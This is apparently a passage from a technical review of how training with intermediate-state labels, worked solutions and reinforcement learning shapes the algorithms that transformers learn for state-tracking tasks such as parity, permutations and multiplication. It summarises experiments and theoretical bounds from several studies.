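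### Steering with parity and with unlabelled documents

Preliminary tasks had a much stronger effect. In the parity experiment, models first learned to output 1 if the parity was odd and 0 if it was even, then trained on the full task with three objects. GPT-2 and Pythia models that started from random weights learned the parity-associative algorithm after this, though such Pythia models tended to learn it anyway. The parity task also consistently led Pythia models pretrained on ordinary text to learn the parity-associative algorithm. This is stronger evidence that the task had an effect, because these models would otherwise mostly have learned the associative algorithm.

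The parity labels contained no information that the later labels lacked, because the order of the objects determines its parity. A label for one of six orders carries up to log₂ 6 (about 2.6) bits of information, and the parity label supplies one of them. The preliminary task changed which part of the answer the model learned first. In MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), Li says that models that use a heuristic early in training will "start to build these tricks into their mechanisms".

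The effect of the parity stage persisted after the parity labels were removed, but Li and colleagues do not report how long the stage lasted, so we don't know how short it could have been.

A preliminary task could also lead models to learn the other algorithm, the associative one, without any step labels. Li and colleagues generated 100-word documents whose only words were the six permutations of three objects. Each document mixed four topics, and each topic made some permutations much more common than others. In one topic, a single permutation accounted for 94% of the words. The model only had to predict the next word, so it could do better by working out which permutations were common in the document so far. It never had to apply them. Models trained on these documents from random weights always learned the associative algorithm afterwards. A second set of topics had the same effect.

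Documents with permutations chosen uniformly at random did not change the proportions, so the topic documents' effect did not come simply from more training or from seeing the symbols beforehand. Something about the statistical structure of the topic documents mattered, though it is unclear what. The result is also evidence against the claim that step labels are needed to change which algorithm a model learns, since the unlabelled topic documents did so as reliably as parity labels.

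### How firmly the evidence identifies the algorithms

The patching and probing results always agreed about which of the two algorithms a model resembled. They also varied little between examples. Across ten probes trained on different subsets of the data, for instance, the standard deviation in accuracy was below 0.1 percentage points. The patterns are therefore unlikely to be noise, but another algorithm could still produce them.

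The evidence for the proportions in the table is thinner. Li and colleagues classified these runs by their accuracy at different lengths after 10,000 training steps, without waiting for the full patching and probing patterns to develop. At 128 sequences per step, that is about 1.4 of the 20 passes through the data. If a model still gets the parity right at lengths where it gets the order wrong, it must have a way to find the parity that works better than its method for the rest, but this doesn't show that it finds the rest by merging. This uncertainty matters most for the parity experiment, because those models had practised parity directly and might have kept that skill whatever they learned next.

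The second half of the parity-associative algorithm is also loosely specified. With three objects, the activations split neatly into parity and three pairs of orders. With five, the visible groups mostly reflected the position of one object, which does not determine the full order. Li and colleagues suspect these models combine the remaining information through a brittle mechanism that may rely on heuristics or memorization.

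A model's tendency to learn one algorithm may not carry over to other versions of the task. When Li and colleagues wrote the rearrangements as English instructions, such as "Swap positions 2 and 3", the pattern for Pythia reversed. The pretrained model now looked parity-associative, and the randomly initialized one looked more like the associative algorithm. These models were also trained to give the final order at the end of the sequence, so the change in wording may not be the only reason for the reversal.

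It's also uncertain whether language models use either algorithm when they read ordinary text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* examined more complex problems in natural language and found that models collected the relevant information at the last token, once the question was clear, rather than building up the state step by step. MIT suggests that fine-tuning larger models would give similar results to those of Li and colleagues, because model size had little effect. That is plausible for fine-tuning on the same synthetic task, but it is little evidence of how a model keeps track of events in a story.

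### A correct label that led to a worse algorithm

All the parity labels were correct, but training on them steered models towards the algorithm that generalizes worse. Parity is relevant to the answer, and the procedure for three objects that uses a fixed number of layers also begins with it. That procedure then counts rotations, which move every object along by one place, and uses only the remainder after dividing the count by three. The parity stage taught the models the first half of this procedure, but there is no sign that any of them learned the second half. They seem to have merged the remaining information instead.

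Merging is harder once the parity is separate, because swaps reverse the direction of rotations. For example, moving the last object to the front and then swapping positions 1 and 2 turns ABC into ACB. If the swap comes first, the rotation must go the other way, moving the first object to the end, to give the same result. A model therefore can't merge rotations correctly without accounting for the swaps between them. The associative algorithm avoids this difficulty because it keeps each merged rearrangement whole. This may partly explain why parity-associative models fail sooner on long sequences.

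Parity is easy to find but, unlike the running sum in multiplication, it solves only a small part of the problem. With five objects, knowing it reduces the 120 possible orders to 60.

Li and colleagues also tried an auxiliary loss that acted directly on the activations, like the running-sum loss. They attached a linear classifier to an early layer, such as layer 3, and trained the model to make the parity readable there. In one version the classifier had to recover only the parity, and in another it had to recover both the parity and the current rearrangement. Models consistently learned the parity-associative algorithm in both versions, but they usually generalized better when the labels included the rearrangement. Later layers need the individual rearrangements to merge them, and a loss on parity alone does nothing to preserve them.

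## State tracking with only some of the states labelled

In 2022, Liu and colleagues trained models to track a state over 100 steps while labelling only a random share of the states. As the labels became sparser, a transformer's accuracy held up on the parity of a string but fell substantially on permutations of five objects. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, stayed perfect on both tasks. The number of labels needed therefore depended on both the task and the architecture.

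### Labels at random positions

Liu and colleagues labelled each state in a training sequence at random, with probability p. The model got labels for all 100 states when p = 1, and would get about ten when p = 0.1, at positions that varied between sequences. They repeated each setting 25 times and plotted the average accuracy and its spread. The text defines p as the probability of a label, and the discussion of the results is consistent with this, although one caption describes p as the probability that a state is hidden.

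An LSTM reads one input at a time and keeps a memory, which it updates at every step:

hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, uₜ)

Here hₜ is the memory after step t, uₜ is the input at that step, and g is the same function at every step. A label at step 60 therefore trains the same update as a label at step 3, which is probably why the LSTM could learn from so few labels. A transformer has no built-in update that carries memory from one step to the next.

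Tracking permutations of five objects is also much harder for a transformer than tracking parity. With every state labelled, the best of 20 parity models was 99.8% accurate with only two layers. On permutations, the best model with eight layers was 51.8% accurate, and models needed 13 layers to get above 99%. Sparse labels may hurt more on the harder task because they leave fewer easy examples. The state after two or three rearrangements is much simpler to work out than the state after 80, and full labelling provides these early states in every sequence. With p = 0.1, about 73% of sequences have no label on any of the first three states. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

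Lowering p also reduces the total number of labels unless training runs for longer, and the experiment does not separate the effect of sparser labels from that of fewer labels. Liu and colleagues used between 600,000 and 5 million fresh sequences, depending on the task, so labelling one state in a hundred would still give at least 600,000 labels, about 60 times as many as Uesato and colleagues collected from people. Li and colleagues' transformers learned one of two algorithms for permutations even with every state labelled. Liu and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results don't show whether sparser labels would favour one of these algorithms.

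The 2026 results mentioned earlier are also mixed. Transformers needed dense labels for permutations written as code, but the probe scores in *Refit the Probe* hardly depended on the share of positions labelled.

### Labels that reveal part of a state

Another way to reduce supervision is to label every position but give less information in each label. Liu and colleagues tried this on sequences of 40 steps, training the model to predict only the part of the state that the labels revealed.

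| Task | What each label revealed | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Permutations of five objects | The first value of the permutation | 99.6% |
| Counting modulo 4 | Whether the count was 0 | 99.9% |
| Moving left and right along nine squares | Whether the position was at either end | 100% |
| Matching nested brackets of eight kinds | The innermost open bracket | 100% |

In the counting task, no label distinguished between the counts 1, 2 and 3. The model still had to track them to detect when the count returned to 0. In the permutation task, a label with five possible values carries at most about 2.3 bits, compared with 6.9 for a label that identifies one of 120 orders.

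The two experiments are not directly comparable, so they don't establish that transformers tolerate vague labels better than missing ones. The sequences here were shorter, and the table shows the best of 25 runs instead of the average.

### Feeding the states back in

The parity models described at the start generalized once they wrote out each state and read it back. Writing out the states alone was not enough, and the result depended on two changes to training.

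Liu and colleagues alternated inputs and states in a single sequence, a format known as a scratchpad. For the string 1011, the model reads "1, odd, 0, odd, 1, even, 1" and has to predict "odd". The earlier states are correct labels during training and the model's own predictions at test time. The model can work out the next state from just the latest state and the latest bit.

The model can still ignore the written states and count the ones as before. Liu and colleagues found that the scratchpad alone brought no improvement on longer strings. They then added a recency bias, which makes attention favour nearby tokens, so the latest state and bit became much easier to use than distant ones. After training on 40-bit strings, these models stayed accurate on strings of up to 128 bits. They also handled strings with anywhere from 5% to 95% ones, although the training strings were about half ones.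 Liu and colleagues did not expect the recency bias to help without the scratchpad, since parity depends equally on every bit.

This evidence is behavioural, since Liu and colleagues did not intervene on activations to confirm that the model updates a running parity. Updating a running parity would also be slower, because the model would work step by step instead of processing all the bits at once.

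### Traces compared with answers, in theory

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) gives a more general, theoretical account of how much intermediate states can help by comparing how many training examples a learner needs with full traces and with answers only.

In their model, an unknown rule f reads a string and produces the next token. Repeating this T times produces a trace of T tokens, and the last one is the answer. A learner with chain-of-thought supervision sees the whole trace for each training example, while one with end-to-end supervision sees only the answer. Both must then predict the answer on new inputs from the same distribution.

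The learner knows a class of rules that includes f. The usual measure of how flexible such a class is, for yes-or-no outputs, is its VC dimension d. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a rule matching every possible pattern of outputs. In ordinary yes-or-no learning, the number of examples needed is proportional to

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε,

where ε is the error rate allowed and δ is the probability that learning fails.

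With full traces, Hanneke and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed is at most

(c/ε) · (log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)).

The constant c depends on the class of rules but not on T, so a task with a thousand steps doesn't necessarily need more examples than one with ten. An earlier bound grew with the logarithm of T.

With answers only, the number of examples can grow in proportion to T but no faster. Hanneke and colleagues showed that almost any pattern of growth between constant and linear occurs for some class of rules. Traces therefore greatly reduce the number of examples needed for some tasks but make little difference for others. Hanneke and colleagues also proved that no single measure of a class's complexity can both identify every class with slower than linear growth and bound how fast the number of examples grows.

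Traces help because they let the learner eliminate any candidate rule that gets even one step wrong. If the learner sees only the answer, it has to keep every rule that produces the right final token, including those that make mistakes along the way.

But these results count examples, and a full trace contains T labels, where T is the length of the task. If n traces are enough, the learner needs nT labels. With only answers, the learner needs a number of examples proportional to T in the worst case, each with one label. In that case, the number of labels grows in proportion to T for both kinds of supervision.

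### Choosing which states to label

Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, proved that a learner can do much better if it chooses which states to have labelled. They study semiautomata, which are systems with a state that changes according to a fixed rule:

sₜ = π(sₜ₋₁, wₜ)

Here sₜ is the state after step t and wₜ is the input at that step. For parity, the state is odd or even, and π flips it whenever the input is 1. For permutations, the state is the current order.

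The learner does not know π, only a class of candidate rules that contains it. It can submit any starting state and any sequence of inputs, and ask for the state at the end. Each request costs one label, however many steps the sequence has. The aim is to predict the final state of sequences with T steps. A learner that labels full traces needs on the order of dT labels in the worst case, where d is a version of the VC dimension for more than two outputs. A learner that labels only final states also needs on the order of dT. The method of Rajaraman and colleagues needs

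2^(Õ(√log T)) · d · log|S| · log²(1/ε) · log(1/δ) / ε,

where |S| is the number of possible states and the tilde hides smaller factors. The term with T grows more slowly than any power of T, including √T.

Suppose T is 65,536. The learner could divide each sequence into 256 blocks of 256 steps and query the state at the end of every block. Each block is then a short problem with known starting and ending states. A model that solves blocks can solve the full sequence by running 256 times, starting each time from the state it just predicted.

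Errors build up across blocks. In the worst case, the error rate on full sequences is 256 times the error rate on blocks, so keeping the full-sequence rate below one in four requires a block error rate below one in 1,024. Training a single model to that accuracy on fully labelled blocks would take about as many labels as labelling full sequences.

Rajaraman and colleagues avoid this with boosting, a technique that combines several weak models into an accurate one. Each model only has to be right three times out of four. Every new model trains mainly on blocks that the earlier ones got wrong, and the models then vote. The number of models needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of blocks. Apart from logarithmic factors, the labels required are

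dτ + dT/τ,

where τ is the length of a block. The first term pays for labelling every step inside the chosen blocks, and the second for the block boundaries that the learner needs in order to find hard blocks. The sum is smallest when τ = √T. For this example it is 512d, compared with 65,536d for full traces.

The final method applies the same idea inside each chosen block, dividing it again instead of labelling all 256 of its steps. The best division uses 2^(√log₂ T) pieces at each level, which is 16 here, so the lengths go from 65,536 to 4,096, 256, 16 and 1. At the lowest level, the model learns single transitions from a state and an input to the next state.

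Extra levels help only if the learner can find hard blocks without wasting many sequences. Rajaraman and colleagues test every block in a sequence and pick one at random from those on which the current models do badly. They take at most one block per sequence, so the training examples stay independent. If they instead picked one block at random from each sequence and kept it only if it was hard, they would waste most sequences once hard blocks became rare, and further levels would not improve on √T.

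The result describes how the amount of supervision needed grows with T, but doesn't guarantee a reduction at any particular length. The number of sequences needed includes a factor of (log L)^(O(H)), where L is the number of pieces at each level and H is the number of levels. For T = 65,536, log₂ L and H are both 4. The factor is then 256 if the unspecified constant in the exponent is 1, but 65,536 if it is 2, which would eliminate the reduction. Rajaraman and colleagues ran no experiments that might settle the question.

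Log T labels per sequence are enough under the stronger assumption that some learning method makes only a limited number of mistakes on single transitions, even if an adversary chooses the transitions. A binary search shows how a logarithm can arise. If a model's final state is wrong, the learner asks for the correct state at the halfway point. The model made a mistake in the second half if it was right at that point, and in the first half if it wasn't. The learner then searches the half with the mistake in the same way. For 65,536 steps, 16 questions are enough to find a transition that the model got wrong.

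### Conditions behind the saving

These savings depend on three assumptions, each of which may fail for a language model.

The next state must depend only on the current state and input, and the same rule must apply at every step. Otherwise a block from the middle of a long problem would not be a valid short problem. The trained model must also follow these restrictions, which rules out ordinary transformers that attend to the whole history. Rajaraman and colleagues note that a state can be a block of tokens, so their setting allows a fixed attention window. They also assume the rule is deterministic.

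The learner must be given a class of rules that contains the true one. This requirement is reasonable for arithmetic or simple pattern matching, but it is hard to say what the class would be, or what would count as the state, for tasks such as writing a legal argument.

Finally, the learner must be able to choose which labels it gets, and a label after 4,096 steps must be as easy to obtain as a label after one. Rajaraman and colleagues acknowledge that this may look artificial, but reply that for tasks such as modular arithmetic, a computer working in parallel can find the state after t steps in time proportional to log t, whereas writing out every state takes time proportional to t. However, the total work in the parallel computation still grows with t. A person labelling the state after 4,096 steps would usually have to go through all of them, so using fewer labels would not save much effort.

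The theory's bound does not apply to Liu and colleagues' experiment with random labels, because their models received labels at random positions and could not request others. The LSTM is closer than the transformer to the kind of model the theory assumes, because it applies the same update repeatedly. It did well with sparse labels without choosing which positions were labelled, at least on these two tasks.

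### What a low error rate leaves open

Both sets of bounds concern only whether the final state is right, so they cannot distinguish between correct procedures, such as keeping a running parity and counting.

The theory's guarantees also apply only to new inputs from the training distribution. Liu and colleagues' parity models failed mainly on strings that were rare in training, so they could still satisfy a guarantee of 99% accuracy.

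A correct final state also doesn't show that the states before it were correct. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-32B an explicit rule for adding numbers one column at a time and asked it to write every intermediate state. The model added 90 of 100 pairs of five-digit numbers correctly, but it wrote a correct sequence of states for only 24 of those 90.

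The method of Rajaraman and colleagues chains its models together so that the final predictor works through a sequence block by block. This part of the procedure is known in advance because of the chaining, not the labels.

### When the number of traces determines the update

*How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a simpler model in which the amount of supervision does determine the learned procedure. The task is linear regression, in which the model estimates D weights from L examples. Each example gives some inputs and their weighted sum plus noise. The traces come from gradient descent, which starts with all weights at zero and improves the estimate over K steps. The model learns to predict each estimate from the examples and the previous estimate.

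Takanami and Pehlevan fixed most of the model's parameters, so its update has the form

sₖ₊₁ = sₖ + (1/L) X(XᵀAsₖ + ηy),

where sₖ is the current estimate, X contains the inputs, y contains the sums and η is the step size. Training adjusts only the matrix A. The model carries out gradient descent exactly if A is −η times the identity matrix, which means that its whole learned procedure can be read from A.

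With M training problems, the model learns full gradient descent if

M(K − 1)/D > max(1, D/L).

Counting equations explains this threshold. The matrix A has D² unknown entries. The first step of a trace provides no information about them, because A multiplies an estimate of zero. Each later step provides min(L, D) equations. With D = 96 weights, L = 192 examples per problem and two-step traces, the model needs more than 96 problems. With only 60 examples per problem, it needs at least 154. Longer traces have more informative steps, so the model needs fewer problems.

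Above the threshold, the model can keep following gradient descent past the end of its training traces. Below it, when there are more examples than weights, the model follows gradient descent only in the directions that the traces covered. In other directions its mistakes accumulate, and the squared error eventually grows with the square of the number of steps.

When there are fewer examples than weights, adding traces can at first make the model do worse on long runs. A partly learned update may amplify its own errors each time the model applies it. With enough further traces, the model learns the correct update and the problem disappears. A developer who tested only a small increase in supervision could wrongly conclude that more would be harmful.

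This result directly links the amount of process supervision to the learned algorithm, which the bounds on final error cannot do. But the fixed parameters already gave the model most of the structure of gradient descent, so the traces only had to determine one matrix. Takanami and Pehlevan report the same qualitative behaviour in less restricted attention models. Such a precise threshold is still unlikely to carry over to a language model, which could fit its traces with many different procedures.

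### Beyond the longest trace

Barman and colleagues approach the same uncertainty through an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their past answers fit ordinary addition and a function Kripke called "quus" equally well. Quus gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Asked for 68 + 57, a person following addition would answer 125, while a person following quus would answer 5.

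The argument applies to traces as well as answers, since a finite set of traces also fits many rules that differ on longer inputs. To see what happens in practice, Barman and colleagues trained models to judge whether a claim holds for every item in a sequence, such as whether all the numbers are positive. The trace records whether the claim is still true after each item. For 4, 7, −2, 5, it would be true, true, false, false. The task is a semiautomaton with two states, which is about as simple as state tracking can be.

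Models trained on these traces stayed accurate further beyond the training length than models trained only on answers, but their accuracy still collapsed eventually. Giving a larger model the rule in its prompt had a similar effect. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct did better on short and moderate sequences when instructed to scan from left to right and switch to false at the first counterexample, but it still failed on long ones.

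Their experiments on addition show a similar pattern for auxiliary losses. They fine-tuned language models on sums of limited length and tested them on longer numbers. One method added numerical features to the input and used auxiliary losses for quantities such as digit position and carries. Another, based on the existing Abacus technique, marked each digit's column and used no intermediate labels.

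| Model and method | Training lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary fine-tuning | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, features and auxiliary losses | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary fine-tuning | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, features and auxiliary losses | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, column markers | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

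In Llama, the features and losses raised a probe's accuracy at reading the last digit of the sum from 12.7% to 84.8%. The model therefore held much more useful information about the answer, yet it still failed almost completely on numbers three or four digits longer than those in training. The experiment does not separate the effect of the labels from that of the features. The column markers did best on the longest numbers, even though they contained no information about carries. As with the spaces between digits in multiplication, changing how the model received the numbers helped more than labelling intermediate quantities, at least on numbers that much longer than those in training.

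Kripke's argument applies equally to models that continue correctly, so it does not predict these failures. Liu and colleagues also trained their LSTM and their transformer with a recency bias on a finite set of short strings, and both continued correctly at three times the training length. Their labels were consistent with just as many wrong continuations. The difference was the architecture, which made repeating the same update the easiest way to fit the labels.

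## Parity: rare worked solutions and the one-third threshold

How well a transformer learns from written states also depends on how many of its training examples contain them. Tsilivis and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to find the parity of 50 bits from a mixture of worked solutions and answers alone. When a quarter of the examples contained every running parity, the models still did no better than chance. Brief reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers then raised their accuracy to 100%. The models had already learned the step-by-step procedure from the worked solutions, and the reward made them use it every time.

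### Two formats for the same answer

Each training example was a random string of bits followed by a response in one of two formats. With probability p, the response gave the running parity after every bit, ending with the parity of the whole string. Otherwise it gave only the final parity. For 1111, the long response is "odd, even, odd, even" and the short one is "even". Both formats finish with a token that marks the end of the response. Nothing in the string indicated which format would follow.

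Tsilivis and colleagues trained small transformers from random weights for 50,000 updates, each on 256 new examples. They tested the models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. At p = 0.75, the models soon wrote long responses and got every answer right. When p was small, they wrote short responses and were right about half the time. On 25-bit strings, the models went from chance accuracy to success at around p = 1/3.

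The short format is hard because a model can't improve at it gradually. A procedure that uses only 49 of the 50 bits predicts the parity no better than a guess. In the long format, each token depends only on the previous token and one bit. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable bound on how well transformers learn full parity with written steps and a much less favourable one without them. The weaker bound is consistent with the experiments, though it doesn't prove that the short format is hard. Even a shallow transformer can represent parity by counting, so model size is not the obstacle.

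### Why the threshold is one third

A model that can't compute the parity directly can still learn how often each format occurs. For the string 1111, it would end up with these probabilities:

| Response | Probability | At p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| odd, even, odd, even | p | 25% |
| odd | (1 − p)/2 | 37.5% |
| even | (1 − p)/2 | 37.5% |

The model has to guess in the short format, so it divides that share equally between "odd" and "even". (A real model would soon learn the answers for four-bit strings, but not for 50-bit ones.)

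Greedy decoding chooses one token at a time. Two of the three responses begin with "odd", the parity of the first bit, and their combined probability is p + (1 − p)/2, which is always more than half. The model therefore writes "odd". This token fits both formats, so the model now has to either continue, which has probability p, or stop, which has probability (1 − p)/2. It continues only if

p > (1 − p)/2, or p > 1/3.

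At p = 0.25, the model stops and answers "odd" for 1111, which is wrong. Below the one-third threshold, it always answers with the parity of the first bit, which matches the parity of the whole string half the time.

Tsilivis and colleagues prove the same threshold for a simpler model, a series of linear classifiers, one for each output token. In their proof, the probability of continuing after the first token is 2p/(1 + p) and the probability of stopping is (1 − p)/(1 + p). These are the two probabilities above divided by their sum. One intermediate line of the proof swaps the cases above and below one third, but the final result states them correctly.

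They also show that the threshold doesn't depend on the details of the linear model. A classifier whose features include products of any subsets of the bits would still learn the same probabilities for the first token, as long as the product of all the bits isn't among them. The guarantee weakens near p = 1/3, where continuing and stopping are almost equally likely and a small error can change the decision. Transformers were also difficult to train there.

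### How rewarding answers doubles the odds

Tsilivis and colleagues tried three reinforcement learning methods. The simplest, STaR, samples responses from the model, discards the wrong ones and trains the model on the rest.

Suppose a model writes long responses with probability p and always gets them right, while its short responses are right half the time. Among all its responses, a share p are long and correct, and a share (1 − p)/2 are short and correct. If training keeps only the correct ones, the odds of a long response become

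p / ((1 − p)/2) = 2 · p/(1 − p),

which is twice the original odds. The model learns to reproduce these proportions, and the next round doubles the odds again. In terms of the share of long responses,

pₙ₊₁ = 2pₙ / (1 + pₙ).

The threshold p = 1/3 corresponds to odds of 1 to 2. A model that starts at p = 0.25 has odds of 1 to 3, so one round is enough to take it to 2 to 3, or a share of 40%. A model that starts at p = 0.01 needs six rounds:

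| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long responses | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.5% | 13.9% | 24.4% | 39.3% |

The proof contains the same formula but allows for training errors, which can build up from round to round. To be safe, it requires the share to pass 40% instead of 33.3%, which gives

n > log₂(2(1 − p)/(3p)).

For p = 0.01 the right-hand side is about 6.04, so the proof guarantees success after seven rounds. Six rounds would leave the share just below 40%.

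The number of rounds grows slowly as worked solutions become rarer. Even if only one response in a million were long, 19 rounds would be enough, provided that the model had learned the long format and sampled enough responses to include some long ones. Learning the format is harder. The theorem guarantees it with a number of examples that grows polynomially with the string length, but the bound includes a factor of the length to the ninth power, which is about 2 × 10¹⁵ for 50 bits. The transformers needed far fewer examples.

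The reward in the theorem is also stricter than a reward for the final answer alone, because a long response earns it only if every step is correct. This makes little difference in the proof, where nearly all long responses are correct throughout. In the experiments, rewarding only the final answer worked too, except when STaR sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common.

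The odds double because the long format is twice as accurate as the short one. In general, keeping only correct responses multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two accuracies. If a shortcut were right as often as the long procedure, the ratio would be 1 and the reward would not change the odds.

### What the reward changed

Before reinforcement learning, Tsilivis and colleagues also sampled responses according to the models' probabilities. The models wrote long responses with probability p, and their accuracy was (1 + p)/2, or 62.5% at p = 0.25. This is the accuracy we would expect if long responses were always right and short ones were guesses. The same model could therefore solve the problem when it wrote out the steps but not when it answered immediately.

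So the reward elicited a procedure that the model could already carry out, as training on a single token per solution does in a later case. More training wasn't strictly necessary, because if each sampled response has a 62.5% chance of being right, the most common answer among 101 responses should be right more than 99% of the time.

The evidence is behavioural, but it suggests that the model uses its written steps. A long response ends with the same parity that a short response gives on its own. Since the model can't produce this parity directly, it must use the earlier steps to get it. The parity models of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, could count. Tsilivis and colleagues did not test strings longer than those in training, so it's unclear how far the procedure would generalize.

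Reinforcement learning sometimes failed if it started too early. Responses grew longer without becoming accurate, so length alone was not evidence that the model had learned the procedure.

With strings of 11 or 12 bits, ordinary training sometimes succeeded on its own after many updates, and the models gave short answers. These models may have memorized the answers instead of learning a direct procedure for parity, since there are only 4,096 strings of 12 bits and 100,000 updates would show each one about 6,000 times. Memorization might also explain why the number of examples needed without reinforcement learning seemed to grow exponentially with string length.

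### A small share of a large number

A quarter of the examples sounds like a small amount of process supervision, but over the full training run it came to about 3.2 million worked solutions. Results with smaller shares suggest that the absolute number matters:

| Share with steps | Updates before reinforcement learning | Worked solutions seen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20,000 | 512,000 | Success with most settings |
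| 5% | 20,000 | 256,000 | Unreliable |
| 5% | 50,000 | 640,000 | Success more often |

Halving the share made success unreliable, but longer training at the lower share helped. We would expect this if the model needed a certain number of worked solutions to learn the long format. The last row also involved more updates in total, so the comparison doesn't isolate the number of solutions.

Tsilivis and colleagues also tried worked solutions with about half the steps missing. On 15-bit strings, 10% of the examples had every running parity, another 10% had every second one, and the rest had only the answer. The models learned the full format first and the half-length format much later. If reinforcement learning started after 5,000 updates, they eventually wrote almost only full-length responses. If it started after 50,000, they used both formats and got every answer right.

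A length penalty made the later models accurate with shorter responses, but it made reinforcement learning fail from the earlier starting point because those models had not yet learned the half-length format. The reward could only reinforce procedures that the model had already learned.

The half-length solutions could also be enough for a model to learn to answer correctly without reinforcement learning. When the training data had 10% full and 35% half-length solutions, a model learned to write half-length responses and answer correctly under greedy decoding, even though the share of full solutions was well below the one-third threshold.

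Models could become accurate despite frequent errors in the worked solutions. In one experiment, each written parity had a 10% chance of being the wrong update of the previous one, which over 50 steps leaves the final answer almost exactly at chance. Sampled accuracy after ordinary training was also at chance, but some combinations of reinforcement learning method and temperature still produced accurate models.

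Tsilivis and colleagues do not explain this result. A likely reason is that each step was still right 90% of the time, so the model learned to make the correct update the most probable one. Sampling at a lower temperature picks the most probable token more often, which would make long responses more accurate than short ones, so the reward would favor them. This would fit their finding that high temperatures were more harmful when the data contained errors.

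### Multiplication and word problems

Because parity doesn't strictly require written steps, Tsilivis and colleagues repeated the experiment on multiplication and on two sets of math problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and MATH (high-school level). For multiplication, they trained GPT-2 from random weights on 808,000 examples. For GSM8K and MATH, they fine-tuned pretrained Llama models from 2024.

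| Task | Share with steps | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-digit multiplication | 25% | Near 0% | Up to 100% |
| 7-digit multiplication | 10% | Near 0% | No success |
| GSM8K | 5% | Below a model trained on full solutions | Matched that model, then did better |
| GSM8K | 1% | Low | Large gains from most starting points |
| GSM8K | 0% | Low | Gains from only two starting points |
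| MATH | 1% | Below a model trained on full solutions | Gains, partly from earlier training |

In multiplication, the written steps were the partial products and running totals of the school method. When models learned the long format from a small share of examples, their sampled accuracy jumped to about that share, because short answers were almost never right. The seven-digit models did not learn the long format in any of three runs, even though some runs took up to 38 hours on a GPU, so the reward had no correct long responses to reinforce.

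The threshold for multiplication was close to one half instead of one third, probably because of the response format. Short responses began with a special marker and long ones with a digit, so the first token determined the format. Greedy decoding therefore chooses the long format only if p > 1 − p. In parity, the short responses split between two possible first tokens, which lowers the threshold.

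Keeping only correct responses should also shift a model toward long responses faster in multiplication than in parity. If short responses were right about 1% of the time, as they were for Bai and colleagues' answers-only models, and long ones were always right, this selection would multiply the odds of a long response by 100, compared with two for parity.

Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on half of the GSM8K problems and used the other half for reinforcement learning. The reward was 100 points for a correct answer in the right place and a few points for following the format, with no grading of the steps. When 5% of the fine-tuning examples had worked solutions, the model matched the baseline even if reinforcement learning began after a single pass through the fine-tuning data. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so that pass would have included fewer than 200 worked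 solutions, far fewer than the parity models needed.

The comparison with parity is misleading, though, because Llama's original training almost certainly included many worked solutions. At the start of reinforcement learning, most sample responses were short and wrong. After about 100 steps, most were correct and resembled the worked solutions from fine-tuning. After more than 4,000 steps, they were wordier and no longer resembled those solutions. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that the model first reused the fine-tuning data and later drew on its original training. Even with no worked solutions in fine-tuning, two runs improved, and their responses did not get longer.

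Earlier training is an even greater problem in the MATH experiments. These used Meta's instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and Tsilivis and colleagues believe that the instruction tuning relied heavily on MATH. Models fine-tuned with fewer worked solutions gained the most from reinforcement learning. With a 1% share of worked solutions, the 8B model began to write longer solutions that ignored the fine-tuning format, so it probably learned them elsewhere. In one run, the 3B model first put brief calculations in the space for the answer, with little success, and then began writing full solutions before the answer. These experiments show that a reward for answers can bring back written reasoning, but they can't show how few worked solutions are enough to teach it.

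### Rewards for steps and rewards for answers

The parity models needed worked solutions before a reward for answers could help. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens without worked solutions, and compares reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on given solutions.

In their version of the task, only k of the d bits count towards the parity, and the model has to learn which ones. The solution combines the relevant bits in pairs, then repeats this with the results until one value remains. With 16 relevant bits, this takes four steps, which produce 8, 4, 2 and 1 values. The transformer has a single layer with a built-in rule for combining two values, so it only has to learn which values to attend to.

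| Training | Earlier steps the model reads | Feedback on each step | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with teacher forcing | Correct ones | Compared with the correct solution | All steps in one update |
| Fine-tuning without teacher forcing | Its own | Compared with the correct solution | One step per update |
| Reinforcement learning with process rewards | Its own | Judged given the model's previous step | All steps in one update |
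| Reinforcement learning with a final reward | Its own | None | Signal too weak |

Without teacher forcing, the model makes mistakes in its first step, and the correct values for the second step then have no useful relation to what it reads, so it has to learn the first step before the labels for the second can help. The process reward avoids this by scoring each step based on the one before. If the model has wrongly written "odd" and "even", it still gets credit for combining them into "odd".

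This difference comes from the feedback rather than from reinforcement learning itself. Lyu and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can also proceed one step at a time if the reward compares every step with a fixed correct solution. The step labels used by Uesato and colleagues may have a similar disadvantage, because every step after the first major mistake was labelled incorrect, even if the later reasoning was sound.

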